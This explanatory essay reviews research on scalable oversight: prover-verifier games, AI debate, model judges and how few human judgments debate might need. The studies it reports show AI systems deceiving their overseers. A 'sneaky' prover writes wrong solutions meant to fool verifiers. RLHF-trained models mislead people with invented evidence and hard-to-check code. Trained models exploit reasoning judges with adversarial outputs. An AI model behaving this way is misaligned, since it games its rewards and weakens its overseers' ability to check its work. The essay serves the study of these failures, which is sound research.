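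In another test, competing agents each chose sentences to support a different answer, and people had to answer from those sentences alone. On DREAM, people answered 83.8 per cent of questions correctly when the agents had used a small version of BERT to choose the sentences, but only 75.0 per cent when they had used a larger one. People given the full passage scored 93.0 per cent. The larger version was better at answering the questions, so on DREAM the more accurate model judge was not a better guide to what would help people. On RACE, people did slightly better with the larger version.

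Because the evidence agents could only quote, they could not invent misleading arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, write its own solutions to school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, checked them. Training ran for several rounds, each with two steps.

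1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

Each new verifier also learned from solutions written in earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues gave three reasons for using small models as a proxy for people. Models are easier to use at scale, and researchers can vary the gap between prover and verifier. They also argued that if human feedback on advanced systems became scarce, making those systems' work clear to a weaker model might also make it clearer to people.

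The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They excluded four who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments in total. People found solutions harder to check when the prover had trained only to get the right answer. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that they made "nearly twice as many errors" on these as on less optimised solutions. When the prover had trained with the verifier, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as those it wrote before training, although it now solved substantially more problems.

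The researchers called this transfer from small models to people surprising, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. The transfer also depended on the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used to train it. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds.

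The evidence on deception is weaker. In a pilot with ten contractors, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions in later rounds. This suggests that errors that fooled the verifier also became harder for people to spot. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the drop. In another version of the pilot, where the prover's only goal was to convince the verifier, the verifier became more robust, but people's accuracy did not change significantly.

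Each verifier judged one solution at a time and had learned from correct answers, so the set-up was closer to consultancy than to debate. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easy to check. It leaves precise measurement with people to future work.

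Deception can also transfer from a stand-in to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models against three automatic substitutes for human approval. For questions about QuALITY stories, they used one substitute trained on the human verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and another trained on people's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests.

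For each task, they then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes with the story, and the ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Human error before training | Human error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts from the debate study | 42.9% | 58.5% |
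| Reading, chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved the trained models' work more often, but the work was barely more correct. In the reading task, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, their code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

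The programming substitute's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and the correct ones. This resemblance is probably why training against the substitute taught the model to mislead people. It makes the substitute useful to a researcher who wants to predict human mistakes, but it doesn't justify replacing human reviewers, because the substitute reproduced the weakness that oversight is supposed to correct. No opponent argued against the model, so the study doesn't show whether debate would have prevented the problem.

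### Who checks the model judge

If a model will judge in practice, an experiment with a model judge tests the setup that will actually be used, so the judge doesn't have to resemble a person. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes a similar position and evaluates debate as a way to assign rewards, "not mainly as human assistance".

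Developers would have difficulty knowing whether the judge was still reliable. They could ask more models, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors of repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on one test. At a correlation of 0.944, even an unlimited number of verdicts is equivalent to only about 1.06 independent ones (1 / 0.944). Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent either.

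A stronger model may also fail as a check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The trained models scored well with a stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard, but they did so by learning to produce adversarial outputs that exploit the judge. These outputs also did well on common benchmarks, and the researchers warn that judges as strong as GPT-4.1 are vulnerable.

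Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised a different concern in the Quanta Magazine article, which was that the debate experiments up to 2024 used questions with clear right and wrong answers, while many real questions have none. Another model's opinion can't be the final standard on a question about what people value, because the judge is supposed to represent people's views.

Supporters of model judges can reply that people don't have to check every verdict. They could judge a random sample of 400 from the tens of thousands of debates in a training run. If they disagreed with the model in 5 per cent of the sample, the disagreement rate across the whole run would probably be between 3 and 7 per cent. People would have to repeat the check as the debaters learned new tactics.

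But such a check measures disagreement with people, who may be wrong themselves. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study misjudged 45.7 per cent of the trained model's programs, and auditors that unreliable would be little help. Using models for most of the judging therefore reduces how many human judgments are needed, but those judgments still have to be good.

### How few human judgments debate might need

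In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims to have computed an answer in a billion simple steps, each combining two earlier results by a known rule, and writes down the result of every step. If her answer is wrong, at least one step breaks its rule, and her opponent, Bob, names one. The judge reads the step's number, its result and the two results it depends on, then checks whether Alice applied the rule correctly.

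For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. A billion steps require about 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step and 3 give the results. Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. They give a figure of about 20 for a question a million bits long. That is roughly the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question, and harder problems may need more. By the formula above, a computation of a trillion steps needs up to 43.

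The bits in the proof are not human judgments, because the judge applies a fixed rule to two results, which a simple program could do. The proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little checking, and how the count would change if some steps depended on human values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to addressing the second question. It models human judgment as an oracle that the debaters and judge can consult about particular questions. The aim is to find forms of debate that rarely consult it.

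Even one human judgment per debate would be too many for training, but the result is more promising for audits. If a dispute about a long piece of work comes down to one step, a developer could pay several experts to spend a day on it.

Relying on so few judgments also makes each one more important. Suppose all of Alice's billion steps are correct, but people would wrongly reject one in a million of them. Bob could then win on about a thousand steps, and he needs to find only one. A model judge with the same error rate could fail on a different thousand steps, so testing it wouldn't show which steps people get wrong.
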